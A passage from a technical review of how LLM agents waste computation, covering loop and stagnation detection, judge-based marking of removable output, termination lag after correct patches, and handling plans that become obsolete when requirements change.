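Warnings and failures are linked partly because of how the system works. The Audre Lorde run ended with the status "repeated action loop", so the behaviour that triggered the warning was also the recorded reason for failure. Longer runs also have more chances to trigger a warning and are more likely to reach the step limit. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) found that failed runs of a computer-use agent were 2.4 times as long as successful ones. Token count alone distinguished failures from successes with an AUC of 0.80, and their combination of eight signals was not significantly better.

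Repetition is an imperfect sign that a run will fail. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines a loop more strictly than Li and colleagues do. An agent loops only if it repeats a tool call with the same arguments and gets the same result, so checking a page again and finding that it has changed does not count. Across six models that worked from summaries of their own history, 59.5% of the runs with a loop failed, against 33.4% of the runs without one. The gap varied a lot between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed in 48% of its looping runs and 12% of the others, while the much smaller Qwen3-8B failed in 85% and 68%.

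The same study tested a blocker that refuses an exact duplicate of an earlier tool call and returns the earlier result. With Qwen3-8B on CodeGym, a benchmark of tasks that take many tool calls, success went from 25.1% to 25.3% and average token use rose from 23,900 to 24,900. The agent kept proposing calls it had already made. Training the model to prefer the action that later broke the loop reduced the share of runs with a loop from 57.3% to 6.1% and average token use to 12,700, but success was still only 25.9%. Loops therefore wasted tokens but were not the main reason this small model failed.

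Loops may also be rarer in strong search agents than Li and colleagues' results suggest. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared six agents on 830 difficult research questions for which people had marked the relevant documents. Almost identical consecutive queries made up 0% to 5% of the agents' moves. But 77% to 94% of searches added no new evidence, even counting any pages the agent opened before the next search. A few fruitless searches in a row are therefore normal, and a detector that reacts to them will flag many good runs.

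A long fruitless stretch is a stronger sign of failure. In incorrect runs, the stretch after the last useful search was 3.0 to 6.1 times as long as in correct runs. Liu, Zhu and colleagues call this "rational continuation under failed retrieval", because the agent keeps searching for evidence it still lacks. In roughly half or more of the incorrect runs, the agent never found a document sufficient to answer the question. Stopping such a run saves tokens but leaves the question unanswered, and they recommend trying a different kind of query instead. When the agent already has the evidence, they recommend stopping. A live monitor can't easily distinguish the two situations, because it has no list of relevant documents.

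*When Deep Research Agents Stagnate* (Soudani, Lingg and colleagues, 2026) defines novelty as the share of the documents returned at a step that no earlier step had returned. If a search returns five documents and the agent has already seen four of them, novelty is 0.2. Of the three signals the paper compares on seven research agents, novelty was on average the best at separating steps that found new relevant documents from steps that did not. It is a proxy for finding relevant documents, since a search that drifts off topic can return five new but useless ones.

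Soudani and colleagues then built a controller that uses novelty and other signals to decide whether to let an agent continue, suggest a new line of search, or stop it. On the benchmark that Liu, Zhu and colleagues used, it cut an average of 14 searches per question and raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points. When the controller stopped the agent, the agent had found more relevant documents than it did without the controller on 35% of questions and fewer on 18%. This is better evidence for acting on low information gain than Li and colleagues provide. However, the controller also used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose its actions and write new queries, so the improvement may be due as much to the extra model as to the signals.

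### The pilot with redirection

On ten level-2 tasks, Li and colleagues tested a policy that adjusted the run after a warning instead of stopping it. After a loop warning, the system varied how it looked for information. After a warning about missing evidence, it required the agent to open a source. Eight of the ten runs produced a usable answer. The post-warning token fraction was 0.304, compared with 0.638 for level 2 in the main experiment.

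That fall is based on a single run, because the fraction covers only failed runs with a warning and the pilot had just one. Li and colleagues point this out and call the comparison "directional". A lower fraction also does not necessarily mean that fewer tokens were used. If a run uses 10,000 tokens and its first warning comes after 3,620, the fraction is 0.638. If the warning comes after 6,960 instead, the fraction drops to 0.304, but the run still uses 10,000 tokens.

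Eight usable answers out of ten is a better rate than the main experiment's 53 out of 86, but even at the main experiment's rate, ten runs would produce at least eight usable answers about one time in five. Li and colleagues do not report how the same ten tasks went without the policy, or how many of the eight answers were correct. To show that redirection saves computation, they would need to run the same tasks with and without it, several times each, and compare the total tokens per correct answer.

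## Which parts of a run could have been removed

Li and colleagues define waste so that a run with a usable answer has none, however often the agent repeats itself. A second definition counts the parts of a run that someone could delete without losing useful work, and it applies to successful and failed runs alike. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) use it in *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* to separate waste from cost, because a short run may contain more repetition than a long one that needs every step.

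### Marking removable text

Zeng and colleagues record runs with a proxy and a small patch that labels each request with its task. They leave the agent's prompts, tools and control loop unchanged.

After the run, a second language model, the judge, reads every step in order and examines the agent's reasoning, visible text and tool calls separately. In each, it quotes every passage that could have been removed, up to 40. The quotes must match the original word for word so that software can locate them and catch any that the judge made up. For the text it leaves unmarked, the judge lists the later steps that depend on it. The judge is not told whether the run succeeded. Software then deletes the marked text and counts the remaining tokens. The waste is the difference between the original token count and this one.

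The judge sorts what it marks into four patterns:

- Restating: the agent repeats information already in its context, such as a policy from its instructions or a plan it wrote one step earlier.
- Duplicate fetching: the agent calls a tool for information it already has and that has not changed.
- Padding: the agent writes text that does nothing for the task, such as a sign-off or an announcement of the call it is about to make.
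- Detours: the agent explores something that turns out to be unnecessary, such as an approach it later abandons.

The judge's instructions distinguish removable parts of a run from similar parts that should stay. If an airline's agent copies out the rule that basic economy tickets are not refundable, that is restating. If it concludes from the rule that a particular customer's ticket is not refundable, that conclusion is new and stays. Reading an unchanged file again is duplicate fetching, but running a test again after an edit is not, because the earlier result no longer holds.

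### Detours and hindsight

Zeng and colleagues classify restating, duplicate fetching and padding as strict waste, which the agent could have avoided with what it knew at the time. They count detours separately because exploration can be sensible even when it turns out not to help.

Two other papers differ on whether detours count as redundant. Both use ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. *TrajEvolve* (2026) removes one action at a time from a successful run, replays the rest, and classes the action as redundant if the task still succeeds. In one ten-step run, an agent that has to put a clean knife on a side table first takes four steps to search two drawers that don't contain the knife, and the replay classes all four as redundant. The replay test therefore measures how far a run was from a shorter route. *LAMB* (2026) classes an action as redundant only if a sensible agent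 would have skipped it given the information available beforehand, so looking inside an unexplored drawer is not redundant. Better prompts or training may remove strict waste, but to avoid many detours the agent would need to know more about its surroundings in advance.

*AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) compares a run with other successful runs of the same coding task. It merges several of these into a map of known routes, and counts retries, loops and exploration as waste only where they are not in the map. The exploration that a task normally takes is therefore not counted as waste. But if most agents run the tests more often than necessary, the map will include those extra test runs, and they won't be counted either.

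### Deleting the marked text

To check the judge, Zeng and colleagues deleted what it had marked and let the agent continue. They used Kimi-K3, a model that exposes its full reasoning, on SWE-bench Verified and MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of open-ended requests involving many unfamiliar tools. In the first experiment, they removed the strict waste from everything the agent had written up to a certain step, then resumed the run from the next one.

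| Benchmark | Point of deletion | Median tokens removed | Share of agent's text removed | Solved originally | Solved after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 25% of the run | 350 | 19.8% | 81.7% | 81.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 50% | 649 | 14.2% | 86.0% | 86.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 75% | 813 | 15.9% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| MCP-Atlas | first turn | 111 | 47.5% | 75.3% | 65.6% |
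| MCP-Atlas | second turn | 163 | 40.8% | 74.2% | 74.2% |
| MCP-Atlas | third turn | 281 | 32.0% | 71.8% | 73.2% |

The success rate fell at only one of the six points, after the first turn on MCP-Atlas, from 75.3% to 65.6%. Nine tasks went from solved to unsolved and none went the other way. If the deletion had made no difference, all nine changes would go in the same direction only about once in 256 times, so the deletion probably caused the drop. The deleted text was short but made up almost half of what the agent had written so far. An agent may benefit from restating an open-ended request in its own words before it chooses among unfamiliar tools, even though the restatement adds no information.

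The second experiment tested whether the deletion changed the agent's next action. For each sampled turn, Zeng and colleagues generated 16 continuations from the original history and 16 from a history without the marked reasoning. The distance between two actions *a* and *b* is

*d*(*a*, *b*) = 1 − |*T*(*a*) ∩ *T*(*b*)| / |*T*(*a*) ∪ *T*(*b*)|

where *T*(*a*) is the set of tokens in action *a*. If two file-reading calls share two of the four distinct tokens they contain, their distance is 0.5. To compare the two groups, they took twice the average distance between actions from different groups and subtracted the average distance within each group. They then shuffled the 32 actions 2,000 times to see how often chance alone produced as large a gap.

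On SWE-bench Verified, 3.0% of turns changed significantly, compared with 25.0% when all earlier reasoning was deleted. At the threshold used, about 5% of turns would appear to change even if a deletion had no effect, so 3.0% is not evidence of harm. Pooling the turns did reveal a shift, but it was only 1.8% as large as the ordinary variation between samples. On MCP-Atlas, 10.5% of turns changed, compared with 37.9% without any earlier reasoning. The 10.5% is more than chance would produce and is consistent with the losses after the first turn.

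In the third experiment, the judge marked each step's new reasoning while the agent was running. It marked only restating and padding, not detours, because recognising a detour can require knowing later steps. The model then rewrote its response and tool call from the shortened reasoning.

| Reasoning deleted | SWE-bench Verified: share deleted | Solved | MCP-Atlas: share deleted | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
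| None | 0% | 89.0% | 0% | 65.0% |
| Restating and padding | 41% | 89.5% | 46% | 62.3% |
| All | 100% | 73.0% | 100% | 56.0% |

On SWE-bench Verified, the agent did as well without 41% of its reasoning. On MCP-Atlas, removing the marked text lowered its score by 2.7 percentage points, almost a third of the drop from removing all reasoning, so that text may have had some use there.

These experiments support the judge's marks, but they don't show that an operator could save 41% of the reasoning. The model had already generated the deleted text, and each step needed a call to the judge and a second response. The model had also written the restatements before it reached the conclusions that stayed in the context, and it might not have reached the same ones without them. The two experiments that measured success didn't delete any detours.

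A deletion test is also only as reliable as the check that follows it. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) applied one to the finished code from 7,660 successful runs by 18 models. They undid each block of changed lines separately and reran the task's tests. On SWE-bench Verified, an average of 11% of the code blocks in a patch could be undone this way with the tests still passing. But 89% of the apparently unneeded blocks they probed further changed what the program does. The tests also still passed without 33% of the code blocks in human developers' patches, which suggests that the tests often don't check what a change was meant to do.

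### How much output agents waste

Zeng and colleagues then applied the judge to six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on customer service, software and general tool-use tasks. About 18% of the output tokens were waste. On more than 45% of tasks, one agent wasted more output tokens than another agent used in total to solve the same task.

Detours were the largest category for almost all models, so the share that agents could have avoided at the time is considerably smaller than 18%. The comparison covers only visible responses and tool calls, because Claude models return no reasoning text and Gemini 3.1 Pro returns only a summary. Failed runs generally had a higher share of waste in this visible output than successful ones, but the reverse was true of Kimi-K3's reasoning. Models with less waste were sometimes also more successful, which suggests that a good result doesn't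 necessarily require more wasted output.

The share of a run that could have been removed depends heavily on the unit counted. *CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) counted tool calls instead of tokens in 221 GAIA runs by two sizes of the model Qwen3.5. It found that 68.0% of the calls could be deleted or merged with a neighbouring call without breaking the chain of evidence behind the answer. The tasks and models differ from those of Zeng and colleagues, but so does the unit, and the share of removable calls can differ from the share of removable tokens because a short call can return a long document.

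The 18% figure is a share of the output, not of the bill. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, found that input tokens dominate the cost of coding agents even when the provider charges less for cached input. If the agent writes an unnecessary paragraph at step 3 of a 20-step run, the model may process it again as part of the history in each of the 17 remaining steps. Tool results add to the input as well. *Reducing Cost of LLM Agents with Trajectory Reduction* (2025) reports that almost all of the 100 coding runs inspected contained wasteful input, such as verbose build messages, duplicate text, and files that were irrelevant once the agent had found the right one. Zeng and colleagues' audit leaves out this wasteful input because it covers only what the agent itself produces.

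Waste varied much more between benchmarks than between models. It was generally highest on MCP-Atlas, where the agent first has to find out which tools and sources it needs. Longer runs did not consistently have a higher share of waste, so a uniform length limit could cut useful work and leave the repetition in place.

### Faults in the harness

To isolate the effect of the harness, Zeng and colleagues ran Kimi-K3 at the same reasoning effort in five harnesses. On the same tasks, it wrote more than four times as much reasoning in one harness as in another. They conclude that tasks and agent settings affect waste more than the choice of model does. The evidence for tasks is direct, but the harness experiment used only one model, so it shows that harnesses matter but not whether they matter more than the choice of model.

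Some of the waste came from mistakes in the harness code. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenCode, Kimi Code CLI and OpenClaw started the command line in the wrong Python environment, so imports failed and the agent spent many steps retrying. Kimi Code CLI also offered the model a timeout setting that its own software rejected, so the model had to repeat the call. A developer can find and fix such faults from traces, without a live monitor.

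Other waste persisted when the harness changed. On SWE-bench Verified, Kimi-K3 often tried to write out the project's original fix from memory, then abandoned the result. This happened at nearly the same rate in every harness, but hardly ever on MCP-Atlas. The SWE-bench fixes are public, so the model was probably trained on some of them. The number of tools in a harness explained little of the waste, since OpenClaw offered by far the most tools and had only moderate waste.

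A search for removable output would also miss some reasons why harnesses differ in cost. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (Weinberger and Hozez, 2026) compared two harnesses on the same models, tasks and prompts. Claude Code cost 5 to 30 times as much per solved task as Pi.dev, at similar success rates. It took 2 to 7 times as many turns, and its block of fixed instructions and tool descriptions was 12 to 15 times as large. Weinberger and Hozez work for PointFive, a cost-optimisation vendor, which has an interest in finding large cost differences.

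### Reasonable steps in a hopeless run

When Zeng and colleagues cut off internet access on SWE-bench Verified, the agents kept trying to install software and to reach unavailable resources by other routes. The agents produced substantially more output than they did with internet access, but the measured share of waste fell. The judge considered many of the retries reasonable and did not mark them as waste.

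Suppose an agent writes 10,000 tokens and the judge marks 2,000 of them, or 20%, as waste. If the agent has no network access, it might write another 8,000 tokens of retries, none of which the judge marks. The share marked as waste then falls to 2,000 out of 18,000, or 11%, although the agent has used almost twice as many tokens. The judge is instructed to mark an unhelpful variation on an earlier call as a detour, so a stricter judge might have caught some of these retries. But marking individual passages is a poor way to detect that the whole task has become infeasible. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the harness should detect constraints such as a missing network, tell the model about them and end the run if further progress is unlikely.

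*Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao et al., 2026) measures this kind of waste directly. The study took 102 solvable coding tasks and added obstacles, such as a source folder that the agent cannot write to. Each obstacle has a card, hidden from the agent, listing the evidence that should convince the agent it is stuck, such as a refused edit followed by a check of who owns the file. Every step after the agent has that evidence counts as persistence. When only outside help could remove the obstacle, the agent collected enough evidence in 98.6% of runs, but 33.5% of all such runs still continued until they had used up their 80 steps. The agent usually had the evidence early, after 7.5 steps on average. The method depends on knowing the obstacle in advance, which is easy in a benchmark and much harder for an operator.

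The judge can similarly fail to label extra reasoning as waste. When Zeng and colleagues raised Kimi-K3's reasoning effort from high to the maximum, it used another 0.80 million tokens with no measurable gain in success. On the tasks it solved at both settings, the maximum setting cost 1.62 times as much, but the share of waste rose only from 23.7% to 24.9%. The agent took longer routes to the same results, and most of the text on those routes was of some use in following them.

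### Work after the patch is correct

A coding agent can also keep working after it has solved the task. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) measured how long this continues. Their proxy saved the code after every step, while the agent waited for the model's next response. They ran the benchmark's official tests on every distinct version only after the run ended, so the results could not influence the agent.

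If *F* is the first step after which the code passes the tests and *S* is the last step of the run, the termination lag is *S* − *F*, and the share of the run that came after the solution is (*S* − *F*) / *S*. A run that is correct at step 30 and stops at step 48 has a lag of 18 steps, or 37.5%. The medians over successful runs were:

| Model | Benchmark | Harness | Lag in steps | Share of the run |
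|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | SWE-bench Verified | OpenHands | 16 | 35% |
| Qwen3-Coder | SWE-bench Verified | mini-SWE-agent | 12 | 37% |
| Qwen3-Coder | SWE-bench Multilingual | OpenHands | 18 | 37% |
| Laguna-XS.2 | SWE-bench Verified | OpenHands | 57 | 60% |
| Laguna-XS.2 | SWE-bench Multilingual | OpenHands | 56 | 54% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | SWE-bench Verified | OpenHands | 10 | 54% |
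| GPT-6 Luna | SWE-bench Verified | OpenHands | 6 | 36% |

The agents spent 48% to 63% of these steps on verification, such as running tests, and another 15% to 29% on reading and searching the code. These steps rarely made the result worse, but in 1% to 8% of the runs that reached a correct patch, the agent later broke it and submitted a wrong one. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Coherence Collapse*, found five runs in which the agent had written exactly the reference solution and then destroyed it. When they submitted the earlier versions, all five passed.

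The shares in the table are the most that better stopping could save in successful runs. To save that much, the harness would have to stop each run as soon as the hidden tests passed. The maximum share is lower over a whole benchmark, because stopping on success saves nothing in runs that never succeed. Qwen3-Coder solved 43.8% of SWE-bench Verified, so if its successful and failed runs were equally long, perfect stopping would save roughly 15% of all steps. The share of tokens saved would be somewhat larger, since later steps use more input.

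Some of the verification is necessary, because an agent without access to the hidden tests can't tell which of its patches is correct. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3-Coder's first edit was already correct in 82% of the runs that reached a correct patch. Stopping every run after the first edit would still have lowered its success rate from 43.8% to about 36%. For Laguna-XS.2 on SWE-bench Multilingual, the success rate would have fallen from 48% to about 25%.

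Some of the checking appears to be unnecessary. Weinberger and Hozez found that prompts demanding certainty made agents recheck settled facts and run more tests after succeeding, without raising the success rate. *FlowPlan* (Sepidband, Shin and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Code a clearer criterion for when to stop. Before editing, the agent states how the structure of a function should change, and afterwards a tool checks whether it changed as planned. Without this procedure, Claude Haiku 4.5 used about two thirds of its tokens on SWE-bench Pro after the first substantial edit. The procedure cut total token use by more than half with no significant change in the success rate, though part of the saving came from less reading before the edit.

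### One run under each definition

The agents in the cycling run wrote 1,430 of its 27,530 tokens, and the rest were input. Suppose the judge marks only the second, identical search. The search agent wrote only 60 tokens to request it, but writing the summary straight after the first search would have avoided one model call and saved 9,560 tokens.

| What counts as waste | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
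| Everything in a run without a usable answer | 0% of tokens | The orchestrator marked its answer as usable |
| Everything in a run without a usable and grounded answer | 100% of tokens | The evidence does not support the answer |
| Everything after the first warning | 69% of tokens | The repeated search triggers a warning at span 6 |
| Removable output | 4% of output tokens | The repeated request is 60 of 1,430 tokens |
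| All tokens due to removable steps | 35% of tokens | The second search led to an extra model call with a long input |
| Removable tool calls | 33% of tool calls | One of the three calls was a duplicate |
| Steps that other successful runs did not need | No score | This requires several successful runs of the same task |
| Steps after the first correct answer | 0% of steps | The only answer came in the last step |

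## Work that continues after its plan has been overturned

The second search in the cycling run was already useless when the agent requested it. Other work becomes useless later. For example, the code agent's script for growth since 2015 becomes useless once the user asks for growth since 2018.

### What overturns a plan

New instructions, failed tools and new findings can overturn a plan, and so can a result that a subagent delivers after the orchestrator has gone ahead without it. Zhang and colleagues add operational reasons, such as a changed deadline or a competing branch of the plan that finishes first. In a month of recorded coding-agent use, they found 751 cases in which one task was aborted and another started in the same thread within an hour. The interruptions came in bursts, with 24 in the busiest two minutes.

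After a plan is overturned, agents may keep running computations for it, which uses tokens and delays the replacement plan. They may also act on it, for example by shipping an order that the customer has cancelled. The size of one harm doesn't reliably predict the size of the other, because an agent can use 10,000 tokens on an obsolete plan without acting on it, or ship a cancelled order with one short tool call.

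To measure obsolete computation, an operator needs to know which version of the plan each step served and when a new version replaced it. Suppose the user's new request arrives just after the orchestrator has delegated the calculation, and the agents finish the old answer anyway. Spans 11, 13 and 14 then use 6,530 tokens for a dead plan, or 24% of the run. To detect an action based on an old plan, the operator also needs the versions of the inputs behind it. A list of dependents, the later results that used each result, shows how far a change spreads:

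| Result | Made from | Used by | After the start year changes to 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of yearly counts | Search for the five cities | Script | Still valid |
| Script | Table, start year 2015 | Growth rates | Needs a new start year |
| Growth rates | Script, table | Final answer | Obsolete |

Parent links do not record these dependencies. In *Tracking State Footprints*, Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2027) propose recording everything a task reads and writes, which they call its footprint. The footprint covers the agent's context, the orchestrator's plan and outside systems such as a code repository.

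The main example is a change to the Django web framework. One agent deletes a stored attribute from a core component, but another agent's code still reads that attribute when debugging. Both agents complete their tasks, and the conflict goes unnoticed until the final tests fail. The tasks run in the correct order, with the second agent starting after the first has finished, but the orchestrator has no record connecting the second agent's code to the deleted attribute.

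Mraz and colleagues ran this task five times under each arrangement. Running subtasks in parallel, with only their planned order enforced, took about 40% less time than running them one after another, but introduced errors. When they added the missing dependencies to the plan, the parallel version succeeded and was still 1.23 times as fast as the sequential one. However, nobody knows in advance what an agent will read, so a cautious system has to record everything that enters the agent's context, including material the agent never uses.

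### Stopping obsolete work on the server

When a harness cancels a request, the server running the model may not stop immediately. Zhang and colleagues measured this delay in vLLM, a widely used open-source server program. Before the model can write the first token of a reply, the server must process the whole input, a phase called prefill. It keeps the intermediate results in the processor's memory for reuse.

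Across 18 aborted requests, the application still received a total of 170 tokens from the old replies because those tokens were already in a queue. That is about nine tokens per request, which wastes almost no computation, but those tokens could complete a tool call that the harness then runs. In a test with a long prefill, the replacement request waited 3.21 seconds for the server to reach a point where it could stop the old work.

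If the server aborts a request and starts the next one from scratch, the delay is

*T*(abort) = *T*(tail) + *T*(full)

where *T*(tail) is the time until the old work stops and *T*(full) is the time needed to process the entire new input. Zhang and colleagues built a system called RETIRE to shorten both parts:

*T*(versioned) = *T*(safe) + *T*(align) + *T*(suffix)

*T*(safe) is the time to reach an earlier stopping point, *T*(align) is the time to check which stored results the new request can reuse, and *T*(suffix) is the time to process the rest of the input. RETIRE labels all work with a version number and replaces one version with the next in five stages:

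1. **Advance.** The server makes the new version current and from then on rejects output from the old one, including tokens already in the queue.
2. **Fence.** It launches no more old work and makes sure that nothing can still write to the results it wants to keep.
3. **Align.** It finds the longest opening stretch that the old and new inputs share and checks that the stored results for it are complete and compatible.
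4. **Resume.** It starts the new request from those results.
5. **Reclaim.** It frees the old request's remaining memory in the background, so the new request does not have to wait.

Zhang and colleagues tested the two improvements separately and together on an 8,192-token input. The input changed 1.1 seconds into prefill, and 90% of it stayed the same.

| Method | Median time to the new reply's first token | Median reduction in paired trials |
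|---|---|---|
| Abort and start from scratch | 1,127 ms | |
| Faster stopping | 1,068 ms | 5.6% |
| Reuse of stored results | 1,011 ms | 10.3% |
| Both | 951 ms | 17.1% |

Starting from scratch is a weak baseline, because vLLM can already reuse stored results for the opening text that two requests share, if those results are still in memory. RETIRE was 1% to 2% slower than this method, but it helped when other requests had pushed the stored results out of memory. In the best case, the new request then produced its first token 6.87 times as fast measured from when the server admitted it, but only 1.19 times as fast measured from the interruption.

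RETIRE made a much larger difference when changes came in quick succession. Zhang and colleagues replayed the timing of the busiest two minutes in their recording, with artificial inputs that shared no text. With ordinary aborts, the server delivered 40,499 obsolete tokens, and only three of the nine final versions produced any output. With RETIRE, it delivered no obsolete tokens and all nine produced output. For a single change, though, RETIRE saves only about 0.2 seconds in a 40-second run. The server also cannot recall an email that an agent has already sent.

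### New information and an old plan

In *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans*, Chen and colleagues ran 30 workflows in which a requirement changed and no software checked the plan. Only three of the agents carrying out the plans had an outdated copy of the requirement, but 28 of the plans were based on the original version. In 15 runs, the agent had the revised requirement but still followed the old plan and took the wrong action. Chen and colleagues defined this measure after looking at the runs, so they treat the result as motivation for the controlled tests that followed.

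Three versions of each input matter: the version the plan used (*F*), the version the agent holds (*C*), and the current version held by the input's owner (*H*). In the shipping example, *F* is 3, and *C* and *H* are both 4. A check of whether the agent's memory is up to date compares *C* with *H*, so it finds no problem. Comparing *F* with *H* shows that the plan used an outdated version.

The existing program S-Bus logs the versions that an agent reads during a session and compares them with the current ones before an action. It detected all 30 changes when the same session wrote the plan and carried it out, but none of the 30 when a second agent inherited the plan. The second agent had read only version 4 of the requirement, so its log contained nothing outdated. Version 3 appeared only in the first agent's log. Once Chen and colleagues supplied the inherited versions, the same program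 detected all 30 conflicts, which showed that it had missed them because it lacked those records.

Their own system, PlanFence, gets that evidence from identifiers stored with the plan. If a planner worked from a review of the requirement, PlanFence follows the links from the plan to the review and then to the requirement. It detected the conflict in all 29 trials that started properly. One other trial timed out during start-up.

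In a test with live model calls, five agents worked on each task, and the requirement changed once after planning. Agents that refreshed their memory only after choosing an action acted on the old plan in all 30 runs. With PlanFence, all 30 runs ended correctly. In a third arrangement, the agent received the new requirement before choosing and changed its action in 28 of 30 runs. None of those runs succeeded, because a later auditing agent still had the old requirement and reversed the correct action. The change therefore must reach every agent whose work depends on it.

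With simulated mobile-network connections, the check added between 143 and 237 milliseconds per action, however often the inputs changed. Announcing each change to every agent took 52 milliseconds per action when changes were rare and 1,196 when they were frequent. Chen and colleagues recommend announcements if there is no more than about one change per action. When relevant inputs changed twice a second and replanning took two seconds, PlanFence blocked all 30 actions. An input can also change in the short gap between the check and the action.

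Listing what a plan depends on is harder when the agent moves through a changing physical scene. *Reflex First, Reflect Later* (2025) instead uses a staleness score that adds up elapsed time, the agent's movement, changes to objects and changes in nearby hazards. The agent discards its plan when the score reaches a threshold. This requires no record of the plan's inputs, but many irrelevant changes can trigger replanning, and a small but decisive change may not.

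### Keep, patch or discard

*Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision* (Chowdhury, 2026) describes a system that sorts earlier results into those to keep, patch or discard after a change, so that it doesn't repeat valid work. The system keeps a result if neither the result nor anything it was made from depends on what changed. Otherwise, it patches the result if a small repair is enough and discards it if not.

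Suppose an agent has searched for hotels, filtered them by location and then filtered them by rating. If the user asks for reviews as well, the agent keeps all three results and adds a step. If the user no longer cares about the rating, the agent drops that filter and patches the next step, which ranks the hotels, to cover the longer list. If the user now wants to be near the airport, the agent keeps the first search, but the location filter and everything after it are out of date.

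Chowdhury tested the rule on CostBench, a set of travel-planning tasks, with 1,080 simulated changes of mind. Restarting cost an average of 119.15 in the benchmark's units. Following the rule cost 67.95 and gave correct results in every case, so reusing the results that were still valid saved 43% of the cost of a restart. Finishing the old plan was never correct, and keeping every earlier result was correct only 67% of the time. The size of the saving depends on what users change. In two thirds of these cases, the user only lengthened or shortened the task, which left the earlier steps valid. The saving would be smaller if users replaced their preferences more often.

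The savings also depend on how the system applies the rule. GPT-4o recovered only 44% of the possible savings when it judged each result separately, because it discarded too much. It recovered 90% when it classified the change once and ordinary software worked out the consequences from the recorded dependencies, even when the changes were worded indirectly. Judging each result separately can also keep too much. In the airport example, the user's rating requirement hasn't changed, so a model that can't see that the hotel list is out of date would judge the rating filter still valid. Chowdhury proves that no fixed rule restricted to such local information can always be safe while redoing as little work as possible.

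Old text in the agent's context may be a problem even if the results are valid. In 120 runs with GPT-5, agents that kept the existing files and state along with the full message history succeeded 11% of the time, no better than after a restart. Keeping the state but replacing the history with a summary of what was done and what remained raised the success rate to 52%. This second setup resembles a restart that keeps earlier code edits.

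The rule assumes that discarding a result has no consequences outside the system. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, consider actions that do have outside consequences. An agent can exactly undo some actions, such as creating a file. It can only compensate for others, such as by cancelling a ticket for a fee, and a settled payment may be impossible to take back. They define the loss from a change as the loss from compensation plus the loss from abandoned work. Their algorithm finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instruction and goes back to the step before it.

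In tests with DeepSeek-V3 and simulated tools, this gave results about as good as a full restart and wasted 14.6 times fewer steps. But the algorithm looks for conflicts only among actions it cannot exactly undo. An outdated hotel filter changes nothing outside the system, so the algorithm would not go back because of it, and the agent would have to notice the outdated filter itself. A complete system would probably need both methods.

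### Repair, replan or abandon

An agent with a broken plan can repair it, write a new one, or give up and hand the goal to a person. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, compares the value of each option:

Repair = *V* − Δ(*d*) − *c*ᵣ(*d*) − σ*n*δᵣ(*d*)

Replan = *V* − *c*ₚ − σ*n*δₚ

Abandon = *W*

*V* is the value of completing the best new plan, and *W* is the value of giving up. The depth of the damage, *d*, is the share of the *n* remaining actions that the agent must recheck. Δ is the quality lost by patching the old plan, and *c*ᵣ and *c*ₚ are the amounts of computation used by repairing and replanning. The two δ terms measure how much of the plan each option changes. The stability price, σ, is the loss that each changed action causes for the people and agents who rely on the plan.

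Repair becomes more expensive as the damage gets deeper, while the cost of replanning stays the same, so there is a threshold between them. Tewari illustrates the model with *n* = 30, *V* = 40, *c*ₚ = 3, δₚ = 0.8, *c*ᵣ = 6*d*^1.2, Δ = 8*d*^1.5 and δᵣ = 0.25*d*. With those values, the total costs to subtract from *V* are:

| Depth of damage | Repair, σ = 0 | Replan, σ = 0 | Repair, σ = 0.25 | Replan, σ = 0.25 |
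|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 9.0 |
| 0.5 | 5.4 | 3.0 | 6.4 | 9.0 |
| 0.8 | 10.3 | 3.0 | 11.8 | 9.0 |

If nobody else relies on the plan, the agent should switch from repairing it to replanning at a depth of about 0.32. With a stability penalty of 0.25, it should switch at about 0.65. If handing the goal to a person is worth 32, the agent should never replan under that penalty, because a new plan is worth only 31. It should repair the plan at a depth of 0.5, where repair is worth 33.6, and hand the goal over at 0.8, where repair is worth 28.2.

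The depth depends on how the actions are connected. The cycling plan has three actions in a chain: find the counts, compute the rates and write the answer. The agent has to check all three if the first breaks, two if the second breaks and one if the third breaks, for an average of two. In general, the average is 1 + *R*/*n*, where *n* is the number of actions and *R* is the number of pairs in which one action depends on the other, directly or through other actions. For this plan, that is 1 + 3/3. If the three actions were independent, the average would be one. Plans with parallel parts can therefore have more actions break before replanning becomes worthwhile.

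Tewari also shows that measuring the damage is worthwhile only if the damage could be either above or below the threshold. If writing a new plan takes almost no effort, the main reason to keep an old one is that others depend on it. An operator who sets no penalty for changing plans should then expect agents to rewrite them at almost every disturbance.

The numerical checks in the paper confirm the mathematics, but the values in the example are not measurements from real agents. The best outside evidence comes from *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (2026), which compares travel-planning systems. Tewari reports that repairs in that comparison preserved 86% to 92% of an itinerary, while full replanning preserved 57% to 65%. Replanning had a higher success rate than structured repair only when several disruptions coincided and the strongest model did the replanning. These results fit the theory's general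 pattern but do not test its thresholds. To use the theory, an operator would still have to estimate the quality lost through repair, for example by trying both repair and replanning on the same disruptions.

### How well agents notice

These methods are most useful if agents can't reliably handle the change themselves. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can do so on 165 web tasks. The simulated user first gave a request that was incomplete, mistaken or too detailed, then corrected it when the agent was 60% of the way through.

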